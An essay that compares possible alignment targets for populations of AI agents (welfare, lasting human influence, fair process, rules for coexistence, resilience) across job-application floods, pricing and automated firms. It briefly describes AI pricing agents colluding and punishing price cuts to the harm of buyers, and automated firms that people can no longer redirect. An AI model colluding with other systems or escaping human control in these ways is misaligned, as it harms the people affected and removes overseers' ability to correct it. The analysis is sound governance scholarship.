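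Improving monitoring works better than raising fines. If the inspector catches 60% of rule-breakers and wrongly fines 1% of innocent users, a fine of 6 is enough to deter rule-breaking, and an innocent user loses only 0.06 on average. Monitoring of this kind requires knowing which agent did what and who owns that agent. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Establishing Foundational Principles and Thresholds for Multi-Agent AI Governance*, a memo based on a 2026 workshop, therefore recommends standard IDs for agents, tests of how agents behave together, and continuous monitoring.

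Some rules need hardly any punishment. The American Economic Association lets each economist looking for a job send a special signal of interest to just two employers. The signals are meaningful because they are scarce, and an AI system that writes a thousand perfect letters still can't send a third signal. A job site could give all its applicants a similarly limited number of signals.

AI systems could in theory also follow a rule without any threat. Edelman and colleagues note that people often ask what would happen if everyone reasoned as they do, which is why many people vote even though one vote rarely changes the result. A hundred systems that reasoned this way would all hold back. But a user whose system held back alone would still lose out, so a rule would have to restrain the others too.

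*Institutional AI* (2026) proposes "system-level alignment", which means designing roles, incentives, monitoring and accountability so that agents behave as intended under outside constraints. A second paper, also called *Institutional AI* (2026), applies the approach to AI sellers that collude and treats alignment mainly as a question of whether agents' surroundings make compliance worthwhile.

But it is unclear whose intentions the rules should serve. The first paper's definition requires agents to follow the preferences of "the human modellers", which leaves out most of the people the agents affect. The pricing agents already had a lasting arrangement of their own, in which retaliation discouraged price cuts, and it helped sellers at buyers' expense.

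Trivedi and colleagues can reply that their definition of cooperation requires an arrangement to be beneficial, not just stable. They add that people tend to resist or evade rules they don't consider legitimate. This reply works only if someone can say who must benefit or whose acceptance counts. Buyers may resent high prices for years and be able to do little about them. Rules for coexistence therefore must be combined with one of the other targets.

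### No fixed target

Finally, Großmann rejects the question of what the target could be. He thinks people shouldn't look for a property that a model or a group of models could have once and for all, because values differ between people and change over time, and AI may change them further. Even if one group of systems is aligned, it has to work with other groups, people and institutions, and alignment has to start again at each level. He prefers monitoring AI's effects on society, responding quickly to harm, and making institutions resilient.

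His example of predictive policing shows why monitoring must continue after deployment. A program sends more police to an area, they record more crime there, and the program uses those records to send even more police. This can happen even if every record is accurate, so someone who checked the program and its data on the first day might find nothing wrong.

Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) reach a similar view by a different argument in *AI safety is not a model property*. A phishing email may say only that a project is due and ask the reader to open a link. The danger is in the linked page, which the model that wrote the email has no access to. The model could therefore reliably refuse to write phishing emails only by refusing to write any emails. The better defences are outside the model, such as software that scans incoming mail and blocks dangerous links.

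Their essay is mainly about misuse, and they expect the argument to be weaker for other kinds of failure. But it may be stronger for diffuse harm. A phishing email at least has a dangerous page behind it, whereas the harm from one job application depends on how many others there are, not on anything in or behind it.

*AI safety is sometimes a model property* replies that it makes sense to act sometimes on the model and sometimes on its surroundings, and that blanket rules don't help. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves make an exception for content that is harmful whatever anyone does with it, such as images of child sexual abuse. The model may also be the best place to act when one developer's model writes half of all applications, though the developer would still have to look beyond the model to learn that it should act there.

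#### Does resilience need a target after all?

Resilience, the ability to recover after a shock, is not enough as an alignment target, because a harmful system can also be resilient. Critch's production web is very resilient because when somebody removes a company, others take over its role.

If the target is resilience, people have to say what they want to preserve. Suppose employers respond to worthless job applications by hiring only friends of their current staff. Firms still hire capable people, and the labour market has recovered from the shock, but newcomers without connections can no longer get in. Whether this counts as resilience or failure depends on whether the goal was to keep hiring going or to give everyone a fair chance.

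Someone who gives up on aligning AI and aims for safety instead must still ask what risk is tolerable, and to whom. *The Conscience Fallacy* (2026) cites an international standard that defines safety as freedom from risk that isn't tolerable, and distinguishes this from keeping a model within limits that its developer wrote. Großmann's own advice also contains goals. He wants those who deploy AI agents to remain accountable and people to build resilience fairly, with attention to who bears the harm.

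Resilience therefore brings back a target. Großmann could accept this and still keep much of his argument, because a target can be temporary. An employment agency could decide that at least a fifth of jobs should go to people without connections, check this every year, and change the figure if it proves wrong. This is quite different from certifying a model before release and assuming the problem is solved. But the agency must set its figure before it sees the results, or it could call any outcome a recovery.

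### The five answers applied to three cases

The answers differ most on what counts as a failure. The table lists each failure with the people or institutions that would have to act.

| Target | Job applications | Pricing | Automated firms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Welfare | Able applicants and employers lose more than others gain. Job sites could charge for applications. | Buyers lose more than sellers gain. Competition authorities would act. | People become worse off, perhaps only after years of cheap goods. Governments would tax or limit the firms. |
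| Lasting influence | Employers can no longer take hiring back from AI. Employers would keep trained staff. | Often no failure, if sellers can still change their prices. | People can't redirect the firms or manage without them. Several governments would have to act together. |
| Fair process | Applicants can't get a real hearing or challenge a rejection. Employers and lawmakers would act. | Buyers have no say in the rules. Lawmakers would act. | Those who lose their work have no effective say. Parliaments or citizens' panels would act. |
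| Rules for coexistence | Nothing limits the flood. Job sites would set and enforce a limit. | High prices are stable but leave out the buyers. Marketplaces and regulators would change the rules. | Firms can ignore limits or move abroad. Governments would need a treaty. |
| Resilience | Employers have no other way to find capable people. Employers and job sites would create one. | Buyers can't switch and new sellers can't enter. Competition authorities would act. | Food or electricity would fail if the firms stopped. Governments would maintain alternatives. |

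Neither influence nor welfare is enough alone as an alignment target. The pricing case is hardest for the influence target, because sellers can overcharge buyers while remaining fully in control of their AI systems, and a target that only protects human control would miss that harm. With the automated firms, a welfare target may reveal a failure only when it is too late to stop them.

The table also shows that a target can be useless if the people who hold it can't act on it. A job site can limit applications right away, but no single employer can, even if it sees the problem clearly.

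### Which answers fit together

A fair process and rules for coexistence are easy to combine, since the process decides what the rules should achieve. *Designing Institutions for Autonomous AI* (2026) sets out principles for organising populations of AI agents, and requires that people keep legitimate authority over shared goals, priorities and acceptable risks. On a job site, applicants and employers could agree on a weekly limit, the site could enforce it, and both sides could review it after six months. The process would change little if the rules couldn't be enforced, and rules made without a fair process could end up like the pricing agents' arrangement.

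Preserving people's lasting influence works best as a limit on what the process may decide. A fair vote could permanently hand the economy to AI systems, leaving the next generation no vote on the matter. Some constitutions already have a similar limit. Germany's doesn't allow even a large majority to abolish its democratic principles. A similar rule for AI could let people delegate almost anything to AI systems, as long as they can take it back.

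Such a limit conflicts with maximising welfare less often than one might think. Suppose keeping people ready to take over from an AI system reduces welfare by 5 units a year, and a failure without them would reduce it by 1,000. If the chance of failure is 2% a year, the expected loss is 20 units, so keeping people ready makes sense under both targets. If the chance is 0.1%, the expected loss is only 1 unit. Someone who cared only about welfare would then stop keeping people ready, while someone who valued influence for its own sake would continue. Davidson's disagreement with Kulveit and colleagues therefore depends partly on how reliable aligned AI turns out to be.

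Measures of welfare are still useful in such a combination, as warning signs and minimum standards rather than as targets to maximise. A ceiling on prices or a floor under the incomes of the poorest fifth avoids most of the trouble with Arrow's theorem, since nobody has to rank every possible society. People still have to agree on the figures, which they can do through a fair process. Großmann's continuous monitoring can then show when the figures need to change.

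The combination is easiest to put in place where one institution already covers everyone involved. A job site covers its applicants and employers, and a legislature covers the buyers and sellers in its country, though it acts more slowly. But the automated firms would trade across borders, and no existing process gives everyone they affect a say. The governments that host most of the AI industry could set limits, but people elsewhere would then have to live with a target they had no part in choosing.
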